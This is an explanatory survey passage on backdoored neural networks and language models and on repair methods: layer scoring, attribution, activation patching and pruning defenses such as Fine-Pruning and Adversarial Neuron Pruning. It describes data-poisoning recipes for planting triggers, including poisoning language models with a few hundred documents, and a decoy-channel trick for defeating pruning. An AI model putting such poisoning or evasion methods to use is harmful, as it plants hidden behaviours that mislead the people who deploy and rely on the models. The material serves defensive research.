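# Repairing backdoored neural networks by locating the layers that carry the backdoor

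## Backdoored networks and the aims of repair

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture or an out-of-place word in a sentence. On all other inputs, the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is code that admits anyone who knows a secret password and otherwise leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Repair means changing a backdoored network so that the trigger stops working but the network keeps its ordinary performance. Much work on repair starts by trying to identify which layers carry the backdoor, in the hope that a defender can then change only those layers.

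Backdoors are a practical worry because many people who use a neural network did not train it themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described two ways a user can end up with a backdoored network, which are paying an outside company to train it and downloading a finished network to adapt. A careful user who tests the network on pictures the supplier has never seen will not find the backdoor, because none of those pictures contains the trigger.

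### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions match the labels on a set of example pictures as closely as possible. An attacker who can alter some of those examples can plant a backdoor without any other access. Suppose the network is trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and the attacker wants it to label any picture containing a certain patch (the trigger) as "airplane" (the target class). The attacker stamps the patch on some pictures of frogs, ships and trucks, relabels them all as airplanes and puts them in the training set. These pictures have little in common except the patch and the false label, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to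 classify any picture with the patch as an airplane. Meanwhile, it still learns what frogs and ships look like from the clean pictures.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) made their test networks in much this way in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, adding 10% triggered pictures to the training set. The learned association carries over to new pictures. As the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes the attack, the network assigns any image with the patch to the target class.

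Some backdoors are narrower and affect only one class. In the stop-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. With a yellow square as the sticker, average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

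Text classifiers can be backdoored in the same way. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It correctly labels a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting by Lesley Ann Warren" as positive, but adding the word "Entirely" to the front changes the label to negative. To plant this backdoor, the attacker inserts the trigger word into some of the training reviews and changes their labels.

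Language models that write text have no list of classes, so the attacker chooses a kind of output instead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and then random tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write). The attack worked with 250 of these documents on models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attacker's effort therefore hardly grows with the size of the model, while the cost of training a replacement grows a great deal, which is one reason to repair the model instead.

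### The attacks that recur in experiments

Tests of repair methods often use four attacks on image classifiers. BadNets, named after the work of Gu and colleagues, overwrites a small patch of pixels in every triggered image with the same pattern, usually in the same place.

The Blend attack, introduced in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a pattern k into the whole of a picture x by the rule x′ = αk + (1 − α)x. The pattern can be a cartoon or random noise, and a small α makes it hard for a person to see.

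Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warp the picture slightly without adding anything to it, shifting its pixels along a fixed, smooth field of small displacements. They also train the network on pictures with other warps and correct labels, so that it learns to respond only to the chosen warp. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 99.55% of triggered pictures, and the network classified 94.15% of clean ones correctly.

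In the earlier *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, the same two researchers, Nguyen and Tran (2020), built an attack that uses a different trigger for each input. A second network takes each picture as input and generates a trigger pattern for it. A pattern made for one picture mostly fails on another. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored network still correctly labelled 88.16% of pictures carrying a mismatched trigger.

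Researchers usually test defences against a narrower range of attacks than this list suggests. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that BadNets and Blend were the attacks used most often. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. More than 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while only about 20% of the papers used the much harder ImageNet-1K. A repair method with excellent results may therefore have been tested on little more than visible patches on small images. This is a gap for methods that search for the responsible layers, because a warp that affects the whole image may not leave its trace in the same layers as a patch.

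### What counts as a successful repair

Researchers judge a repair by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs for which the network gives the attacker's chosen output. Clean accuracy is accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the network labels 9,400 of them correctly, so its clean accuracy is 94%. To measure the ASR, the experimenter sets aside the 1,000 real airplanes and stamps the patch on the other 9,000 pictures. If the network labels 8,910 of these as airplanes, the ASR is 99%. Sun and colleagues also leave out the target class, because a network with no backdoor would label most real airplanes correctly, and counting them would give it an ASR of nearly 10%. Even with this correction, a network with no backdoor seldom scores exactly zero, since it sometimes mistakes a bird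 for an airplane.

ASR and clean accuracy have slightly different meanings for generated text. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. There, ASR is the share of triggered outputs that switch language, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered outputs that do not. A model could have 100% clean accuracy in this sense and still have become worse at everything else, so the measure guarantees much less than it does for a classifier. For the gibberish backdoor, they used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, and their poisoned models went above 200.

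The task of repair is then to turn the backdoored network f into a network f′ that meets two constraints:

ASR(f′) ≤ τ

clean accuracy(f′) ≥ clean accuracy(f) − ε

Here τ (tau) is the highest attack success rate the defender will tolerate, and ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable loss of clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues state the problem in this form. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) set τ at 10% and do not set ε. From the repaired versions that meet this limit, they keep the one with the highest clean accuracy. In the example above, a repaired network that sends 270 of the 9,000 triggered pictures to "airplane" and labels 9,300 clean pictures correctly has an attack success rate of 3% and has lost one percentage point of clean accuracy. It passes if τ is 10% and ε is two points.

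Each constraint is easy to meet without the other. A network that assigns every image to the same non-target class has an ASR of zero, and a defender who does nothing loses no accuracy. Real defences sometimes fail in these ways. Abad and colleagues tested defences on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the data, against an attack that keeps the training labels correct. Two of them (AIBD and Metasift) reduced the ASR only by cutting clean accuracy to single digits, while others preserved accuracy but left the backdoor working.

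Oddly, given this, papers often report only one of the two measures. In the same survey, papers reported an ASR for about 80% of defences from security conferences but a clean accuracy for only about 39%; at AI conferences the shares were 65% and 48%. Some of those defences only detect backdoors and don't change the network, which justifies part of the gap. Clean accuracy is also an average, so it can hide large losses in individual classes.

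Another difficulty is that defenders outside the laboratory usually do not know the trigger. Unlike an experimenter, they therefore have to lower the ASR without being able to measure it before or after the repair.

### Where in a network a backdoor can sit

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by its weights, adds a fixed offset to each result and applies a simple non-linear function φ. In symbols, layer i computes

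aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the list of the layer's activations, one number for each neuron. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for pictures, neurons come in groups called channels. All the neurons in a channel apply the same small set of weights, a filter, to different parts of the picture, so that a channel is in effect a map of where one feature occurs. The last few layers are often fully connected, which means that each neuron reads every output of the layer before.

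Current language models are transformers, which have two further parts that matter for repair, attention heads and the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each position, it divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens and draws information from each token in proportion to its share. The residual stream is the running sum of layer outputs. Each layer adds to this sum instead of replacing it, so a signal that a trigger produces in an early layer can remain available to all later layers. In backdoored versions of the transformer BERT, Lyu found many heads that behave normally on clean reviews but put nearly all their attention on the trigger word when it appears. For example, one head shifted its attention from "brilliant" to the trigger word "entirely".

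Gu and colleagues had already looked for such traces in two image classifiers that had learned their backdoors by the same method. In a network that reads handwritten digits, they found filters in the first layer that seemed only to recognise the trigger. In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to the sticker. They suggest that because stickers appear at many sizes and angles, the network may build up its detector over several layers. If that is right, the backdoor has a distributed signature, a trace that runs through several layers.

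A second experiment by Gu and colleagues shows why the backdoor's location in the network matters. They adapted the backdoored network for American traffic signs to Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might, by retraining all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean pictures and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than that of a network without the backdoor. On signs with the trigger sticker, accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network without the backdoor. The retraining had not removed the backdoor because the neurons that recognised the sticker were in the earlier, convolutional layers.

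### Ways to repair, and reasons to repair only a part

The surest remedy would be to train a new network on trustworthy data, but Song and colleagues point out that the defender may lack the original data or the computing power, or may be running a system that cannot wait for retraining. In most studies, the defender has the backdoored network and a small set of clean examples. Song and colleagues allow 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10.

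Pruning sets chosen neurons, channels or attention heads to zero. Fine-Pruning, one of the earliest methods, removes neurons that respond weakly to clean inputs, since these may respond to the trigger instead. A later method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, removes the neurons most sensitive to small adversarial perturbations. Fine-tuning trains some or all of the weights further, usually on clean data. Some methods add another objective to this training, such as D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored starting point. Purification suppresses the backdoor's component in the weights or activations without deleting whole units. Neural Polarizer, for instance, inserts a small trainable transformation that damps the trigger's features and lets the rest through. Many authors call any repair "purification", but the narrower sense is useful because a unit that contributes to the backdoor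 may also help process clean inputs. A defender can also edit weights directly, by calculating or searching for new values for a chosen few. Methods often combine these operations. Fine-Pruning, for example, prunes and then fine-tunes.

Any of these repairs can apply to the whole network or to part of it. One reason to repair only part is that the unchanged layers keep what they learned in training. How much this protects depends on which layers are repaired. The digit network of Gu and colleagues has about 280,000 weights, not counting biases. Its second convolutional layer holds 12,800 of them, under 5%, but its first fully connected layer holds over 93%, so repairing only that layer would protect less than 7% of the weights.

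A few thousand clean pictures provide little evidence for resetting millions of weights, and training that many weights on so few examples can lead the network to memorise them. The same pictures are more useful when fewer weights can change. Changing fewer weights also reduces computation, especially for methods that search for new weights by trial and error, because the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of weights. Sun and colleagues first use a layer score, which measures each layer's part in the backdoor, to narrow the search to a few suspect layers, and then select neurons within them. On VGG16, a common image classifier, their repair took about 181 seconds, compared with more than 39,000 for an older search method called CARE. Narrowing the search to a few layers cannot account for all of that difference, since CARE also selects neurons before it searches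 and uses a different search algorithm.

These advantages depend on choosing the right part, and researchers disagree about how large that part is. Some prune neurons, on the assumption that a few of them carry the backdoor and the network can do without those few. Others look for the one layer most responsible for the backdoor and edit its weights. A third group purifies a band of layers, or selected attention heads, because they think the backdoor spreads beyond any single layer but not through the whole network. A fourth group argues that the defender should change all the weights, which disturbs the network more but does not require knowing where the backdoor is.

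## Scoring layers by their part in a backdoor

A defender who wants to repair only part of a network must first choose which part, usually by scoring each layer. Researchers compute these scores in four main ways. They measure how far activations on triggered inputs lie from those on clean inputs, use gradients to divide the change in the network's output among the activations, divide that change using Shapley values (a tool from game theory), or change something inside the network and check whether the backdoor still works. These methods need different data, and only the last directly tests whether a layer causes the behaviour.

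### Distance between clean and triggered activations

A backdoored network may label both a real airplane and a frog with a trigger patch as "airplane", but it reaches that answer through different computations, so its activations should differ at some layer. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) looked for the layer where the activations differ most.

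They first take a set Xₜ of clean pictures that really belong to the target class t, and average their activations at each layer l to get a centroid:

âₜˡ = (1/|Xₜ|) Σᵢ aᵢˡ

Then they take any other picture j that the network assigns to class t, and compute the cosine similarity between its activations and the centroid:

csⱼˡ = (aⱼˡ · âₜˡ) / (‖aⱼˡ‖ ‖âₜˡ‖)

The similarity is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. With a centroid of (1, 0), for example, activations of (5, 0) have a similarity of 1 and activations of (3, 4) have a similarity of 0.6. Each layer's score is the difference between its average similarity for clean pictures and its average similarity for triggered pictures.

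Jebreel and colleagues ran six attacks, including BadNets, Blend, WaNet and the input-aware attack, on two kinds of network. They trained each kind on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. In the second half of the network, clean pictures moved towards the target class while triggered pictures lagged behind. The gap peaked at what the researchers call the critical layer. After that, the trigger took effect and the triggered pictures caught up. In some networks the gap had almost closed by the last layer before the classifier, which earlier detectors usually examined.

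The choice of layer greatly affected detection. Against BadNets on GTSRB, the team's detector caught 1.31% of triggered pictures when it used the layer before the classifier and 99.99% when it used layers around the critical one. False alarms on clean pictures rose only from 4.93% to 6.23%. Two older detectors also caught more when they used the layers around the critical one, rising from 0.3% to 96.32% and from 46.05% to 86.19%, so the gain does not depend on one detector's design.

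In a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, only a narrow range of layers was useful for detection. The table gives the percentage of triggered pictures that the detector caught using each layer alone, rounded to whole numbers.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 98 | 60 | 0 |
| Input-aware | 19 | 34 | 6 | 30 | 61 | 79 | 89 | 100 | 99 | 2 |

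A defender without any triggered pictures cannot measure the gap, but Jebreel and colleagues estimate where it peaks. They compute how similar clean pictures are to their class's centroid at each layer in the second half of the network, and find the layer where this similarity rises most. The gap nearly always peaked at this layer or one of the two before it, so their detector adds up the similarities at all three. It flags a picture whose sum falls more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average. With about 1,000 clean pictures, it caught 98.09% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10, averaged over the six attacks, and 100% on GTSRB. The estimate failed in one case, WaNet on GTSRB with the MobileNetV2 network, where the gap peaked outside the three layers, but the detector still caught every triggered picture.

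Distance scores also work on text. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DUP*, measure the Mahalanobis distance of an input's activations fᵢ(x) at layer i from the clean average cᵢ:

Mᵢ(x) = √[(fᵢ(x) − cᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (fᵢ(x) − cᵢ)]

Σᵢ is the covariance matrix of the clean activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A deviation is weighted more heavily in directions where clean activations hardly vary. Hu and colleagues also choose layers using only clean data, keeping the three that best separate the ordinary classes. In a backdoored BERT that classifies film reviews, clean and triggered reviews were heavily mixed at layer 1 but formed separate clusters at layer 5.

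A large distance shows that the trigger leaves a trace at a layer, but the backdoor may not depend on that trace. In one test, Jebreel and colleagues acted as the attacker and trained a network with an added penalty that pulled triggered activations towards the target class's centroid. At a high penalty, their detector caught no triggered pictures, yet the attack still succeeded on 97.36% of them, so a backdoor can keep working after most of the distance has gone. However, clean accuracy fell from 91.45% to 69.13%, so a user would probably have rejected the network.

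### Integrated gradients at hidden layers

Attribution methods start from the output instead. Let F be the network's score for the target class. The gradient of F with respect to an activation is the rate at which F changes as that activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a quick estimate of the activation's importance, but the estimate can fail badly where the network has saturated. Suppose a network computes y = 2x and outputs the smaller of y and 1. At x = 1, y is 2 and small changes in y leave the output at 1. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the estimated importance of y, although y produced the whole output.

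Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a path. The method starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black picture, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and computes for each input number i

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the saturated example the gradient is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so x receives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output.

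Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, carried the method to hidden layers with a quantity they call conductance. It measures how much of the input's attribution flows through a given neuron y. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer itself, along the path its activations follow as the input changes:

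Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dα) dα

In practice, a researcher cuts the path into small steps, multiplies the neuron's change at each step by the gradient there, and adds the products. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) extends the calculation to groups of neurons in several layers.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with ablation, the removal of one unit at a time, in an image classifier without a backdoor. Across 100 pictures, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop in score after removal, compared with 0.07 for the size of a unit's activation. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of 5,484 in the network, was enough to change the predicted class. The product of gradient and activation correlated with the ablation results even more strongly, at 0.92. The researchers attribute this to the test, because removing one unit at a time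 is much like measuring a gradient.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that the result depends on the baseline. For backdoors, a natural choice is to compare the same picture with and without the trigger, so that the method divides up only the trigger's effect. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison at every layer. The defender needs access to the weights and at least one matched pair of clean and triggered inputs, and so must already have an example of the trigger.

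Yang and colleagues use a shortcut that multiplies a neuron's total change in activation by its average gradient along the path. This is exact if the gradient stays constant or the activation changes at a steady rate, but not in general. For example, if a hidden neuron is h = x² and the output is F = h², both change by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. The average gradient of F with respect to h is 2/3, so the shortcut gives an attribution of 2/3, while the full integral gives 1.

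### Why a layer's total attribution cannot rank it

Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that conductance has this property at every hidden layer. The total is therefore the same for every layer and cannot be used to find the one responsible for a backdoor.

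Suppose that adding a trigger to a picture raises the target class's score by 5, and that the gradients stay constant along the path. Each layer has two neurons:

| | Change in activations | Gradient | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| Layer 2 | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | 5 and 0 | 5 |

The totals match because the trigger's whole effect passes through both layers on its way from input to output. Any other layer on that route would also total 5.

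A ranking therefore has to use something besides the total. One option is a norm, which measures the size of the attributions without letting positive and negative values cancel. The Euclidean norm is √(6² + 1²) ≈ 6.1 for layer 1 and 5 for layer 2, so layer 1 ranks first. But the Euclidean norm also depends on how the attribution is spread across a layer's neurons. If four neurons in layer 2 each had an attribution of 1.25, the total would still be 5 but the norm would fall to 2.5.

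Another option is a projection, which counts only the part of the attributions along a chosen direction. Yang and colleagues, for instance, weight the attributions by the direction in which their weight edit would act, then take a norm. This suits a defender who has already chosen a kind of edit.

The defender can also compare the backdoored network with a clean one. Suppose the trigger does not change the clean network's output, and the clean network's attributions are 1 and −1 at layer 1 and −2 and 2 at layer 2. The differences between the two networks' attributions are 5 and 0 at layer 1, and 7 and −2 at layer 2. Layer 2 now ranks first, with a mean absolute difference of 4.5 against 2.5 for layer 1. The norm ranks a different layer first for the same backdoored network and trigger.

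### Shapley values and Deep SHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a layer, treat its n neurons as the players. Let v(S) be the target class's score when the neurons in a set S take their triggered values and the others keep their clean ones. Neuron j's Shapley value is its average effect on the score over every order in which the neurons could switch from clean to triggered:

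φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out neuron j.

This average accounts for neurons that work together, which simpler measures often score incorrectly. Suppose two neurons raise the score by 10, but only when both take their triggered values. Resetting either one to its clean value removes the whole effect, so a test that resets one neuron at a time assigns 10 to each, or 20 in all. Suppose instead that either neuron alone is enough to raise the score by 10. Resetting only one changes nothing, so the same test assigns zero to both. The Shapley value is 5 for each neuron in both cases.

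Shapley values always add up to the full change in output, so a layer's total is useless for ranking layers, just as it is with integrated gradients. Computing them exactly is also very slow, because the number of sets of neurons doubles with every added neuron. A layer with 20 neurons already has more than a million sets, and real layers are much larger.

Sun and colleagues find suspect layers with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation that builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. They run the network on a background set of clean inputs and on a triggered input, and record the activations. For each non-linear unit, the method then divides the change in output by the change in input and uses the result, called a multiplier, in place of the gradient. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If its input goes from −1 on a background picture to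 3 on the triggered one, its output goes from 0 to 3, and the multiplier is 3/4. The ordinary gradient at the triggered input is 1, which would overstate the change in output.

The method multiplies these factors backwards from the output to the layer of interest, multiplies the result by each neuron's change in activation, and averages over the background set. One backward pass replaces the thousands of runs that sampling methods need. However, Deep SHAP treats each non-linear step as a straight line between two points, so it only approximates how neurons combine. Shrikumar and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave strong results and ran faster than conductance, but lacked some of conductance's theoretical guarantees.

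The method requires a triggered input, a set of clean inputs and access to the weights. Sun and colleagues also compare the attributions with those of a clean copy of the network, which someone who downloaded a backdoored network may not have.

### Testing cause by ablation and patching

Researchers calculate distances and attributions without changing the network. In an intervention, they change an activation or weight and record what happens to the output. In ablation, they remove a component, usually by setting its output to zero, and run the triggered inputs again. In activation patching, they run the network on a clean input x and on its triggered version x̃, then repeat the triggered run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the clean run. If the attack now fails, the backdoor depended on that component. Researchers can also place a triggered activation in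 a clean run. If this produces the attacker's output, that activation is enough to set off the backdoor.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a practical form of causal mediation analysis, a method for tracing how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. That portion is the causal indirect effect. For a component m, N pairs of inputs and the attacker's chosen output y*, it is

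CIE(m) = (1/N) Σₙ [P(y* | x̃ₙ) − P(y* | x̃ₙ, with m set to its value on xₙ)]

For example, if patching one channel lowers the average probability of "airplane" from 0.99 to 0.30, the channel's indirect effect is 0.69. The same formula works for ablation, with m set to zero. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a score of this kind for attention heads in backdoored language models.

Ranking whole layers is as hard with patching as with total attribution. In a network where each layer takes input only from the one before, replacing all of a layer's activations with clean ones makes every later layer clean too, so the attack disappears whichever layer is patched. Researchers therefore patch smaller pieces, such as one channel, one attention head or one position in the text. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports patching by layer and position in language models that switch from English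 to French or German after a trigger phrase. In almost every case, information about the trigger gathered at the phrase's last token within the early layers. The exception was the German trigger in the smallest model, where the information appeared at an earlier token and moved to the last one around layer 12.

*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) avoids the problem in another way. Its backdoors make a network give different answers to the same input on different computer chips. The researchers ran the first *i* layers on one chip and the rest on the other, and measured the difference between the two classes' scores. This difference has to change sign as *i* increases, and the layers where it changes most contribute most to the backdoor.

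Ablation can mislead because the later layers may never have received an output of zero in training, so the attack may fail only because the network has broken down. To reduce this risk, *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) keeps the attention head running but makes it spread its attention evenly over the text so far. In the most sensitive layers, changing a single head this way had an effect of about 94.6%. Ablation can also miss components that substitute for each other, like the two neurons that were each enough alone. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), which studies how language models filter lists, handles joint effects by learning which set of heads to patch together.

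A full search by intervention is slow because it needs a separate run for every component. Gradients can score all components in one backward pass, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) warns that gradients can be an unreliable guide to causal effects. A common compromise is to use gradients to pick likely components and then test those by patching.

An experiment in *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) shows why the second step matters. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to study models with the same French and German triggers. These are auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. At layer 15 of a model with 8 billion weights, they found features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly in the attention output, the MLP (the other main part of a transformer layer) and the residual stream.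 Removing the residual-stream features lowered the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%, while removing the attention or MLP features lowered it by at most two percentage points.

Gradient attributions were misleading at layer 31, the last in the model. Three features there each ranked among the top 20 by attribution on at least 68% of prompts, but when Antoun and colleagues removed all three, the share of French outputs rose from 71% to 77%. They conclude that these features reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. The test covers only those three features. Other activations in the last layer must still carry the French output, since all of the model's output passes through that layer.

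Most interventions need triggered inputs, but Sikka, Sur and colleagues used only clean pictures in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020). For each class, they computed which neurons in the second-to-last layer would contribute most to that class on pictures of other classes. When they forced those neurons to high values, a few at a time, accuracy fell sharply in backdoored networks and more gradually in clean ones. The method distinguished the two fairly well when the trigger was a small shape, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.65 when the trigger was a colour filter over the whole picture.

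### Backdoors spread over several layers

A distributed signature looks different under each kind of score. With feature distances, it is a wide plateau instead of a narrow peak. In experiments by Jebreel and colleagues, the input-aware attack comes close to this, with each layer from 5 to 9 catching more than 60% of triggered pictures. Sometimes the plateau has a clear edge. *Plato's Form* (2026) reports a comparison score for language models that rises with depth and jumps at one layer, and treats the layers above the jump as candidates for repair.

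With integrated gradients or Deep SHAP, a distributed signature appears as sizeable attributions in many layers after the researcher applies a norm or a comparison. This pattern is hard to interpret because a backdoor that starts in one layer can also produce it. Every later layer receives attributions for passing on the trigger's effect.

Interventions can distinguish some of these cases. If several layers each contribute to the backdoor, changing any one group of them should weaken the attack without ending it. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a backdoored version of the language model Gemma-2B, where the backdoor becomes active when a user compresses the model by rounding its weights. The researchers applied a correction separately to the early, middle and late thirds of the model, and each time the attack success rate fell as they strengthened the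 correction.

If the layers hold spare copies of the backdoor, removing one copy should do almost nothing. If a single signal instead travels through many layers, blocking it at any of them should stop the attack. The French trigger in the smaller model (1 billion weights) that Antoun and colleagues studied fits the single-signal pattern. Removing a few residual-stream features at any one layer from 2 to 8 lowered the share of French outputs by at least 80 percentage points.

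## Pruning the neurons that carry the backdoor

A network can learn a backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy, which suggests that it had spare capacity and that the backdoor uses some of it. If so, pruning a few neurons could remove the backdoor and leave the network's ordinary abilities largely intact. Most work on pruning concerns image classifiers, but researchers also prune language models by removing attention heads or, as in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), neurons.

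### Fine-Pruning and its fixed layer

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) presented an early and influential pruning defense in *Fine-Pruning*. In a backdoored face-recognition network, they found channels that were inactive on clean pictures but active on triggered ones. (Pruning researchers often call a whole channel a neuron.) A defender can look for such channels without knowing the trigger by running clean pictures through the network and recording the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes channels one at a time, starting with the least active. Liu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%.

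The first channels pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and removing them lowers the ASR while clean accuracy holds. After that, pruning removes channels needed to classify clean inputs, and accuracy starts to fall. In networks for faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, the ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's channels had been removed. Pruning alone lowered the ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

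The second step is to fine-tune the pruned network on clean data, which restores lost accuracy. Fine-tuning alone is less reliable, because a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input receives no gradient and keeps its weights. In the speech network, fine-tuning alone lowered the attack success rate only to 43.5%. Pruning followed by fine-tuning lowered it to 2%, while clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 98.8%.

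Liu and colleagues also showed how an attacker can defeat the pruning step. They trained a clean network, removed its dormant channels, taught the backdoor to the remaining channels, and then put the removed channels back as decoys. Pruning then removed the decoys first. Reducing the speech network's ASR to 13% now lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. Fine-tuning helped because the backdoor was now in neurons that clean pictures activate, and pruning and fine-tuning together brought the ASR to zero.

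A more basic weakness is that Fine-Pruning chooses the layer to prune in advance. Liu and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features sparsely, so removing a channel there changes the network's behaviour more. This reasoning applies to pruning in general and does not suggest that the backdoor is in that layer. If an earlier layer detects the trigger, the signal may reach the last convolutional layer through channels that clean pictures also activate, and a search for dormant channels will miss them.

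In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) backdoored a small network that reads handwritten digits and found that pruning convolutional channels removed the backdoor more effectively, and with less loss of clean accuracy, than pruning neurons in the fully connected layer. Removing two of the 48 convolutional channels cut the ASR from 99.99% to 0.43%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.34% to 99.04%. Removing 150 of the 512 neurons in the fully connected layer still left an ASR of 4.42% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.48%. They suspect that the neurons most involved with a simple trigger tend to be in early layers. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can depend on very few neurons, but it tested only one simple trigger in one small network.

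Fine-Pruning has performed poorly in later tests. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that it left an average ASR of 54.67% across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, and 99.26% against Blend. The fixed layer explains only part of this failure, since the ASR fell for most attacks when they kept the procedure but replaced activation with a better score. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that in object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR below 50% only at settings where the whole detector had collapsed.

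### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

Wu and Wang's method, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), considers neurons in all layers at once. It came out of an experiment in which they multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, and searched for the δs and ξs between −ε and ε that together caused the most errors on clean pictures. For the same ε, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one. Most of their errors were pictures misclassified as the target class, even though no picture contained the trigger.

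The likely reason is that a small disturbance can switch on a dormant backdoor neuron. Suppose that on a clean picture the neuron's weighted inputs add up to 3 and its bias is −3, so its output is zero. If ε is 0.4, the weights can grow by 40% and the bias can shrink by 40%, which gives 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4, and the neuron fires as if the trigger were present. A clean network trained on equally unbalanced data was much less sensitive, so the effect probably doesn't come from the extra training pictures that poisoning gives the target class.

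ANP gives each neuron a mask between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept) and looks for the masks m that solve

min_m { α L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α) max_{δ,ξ} L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b) }

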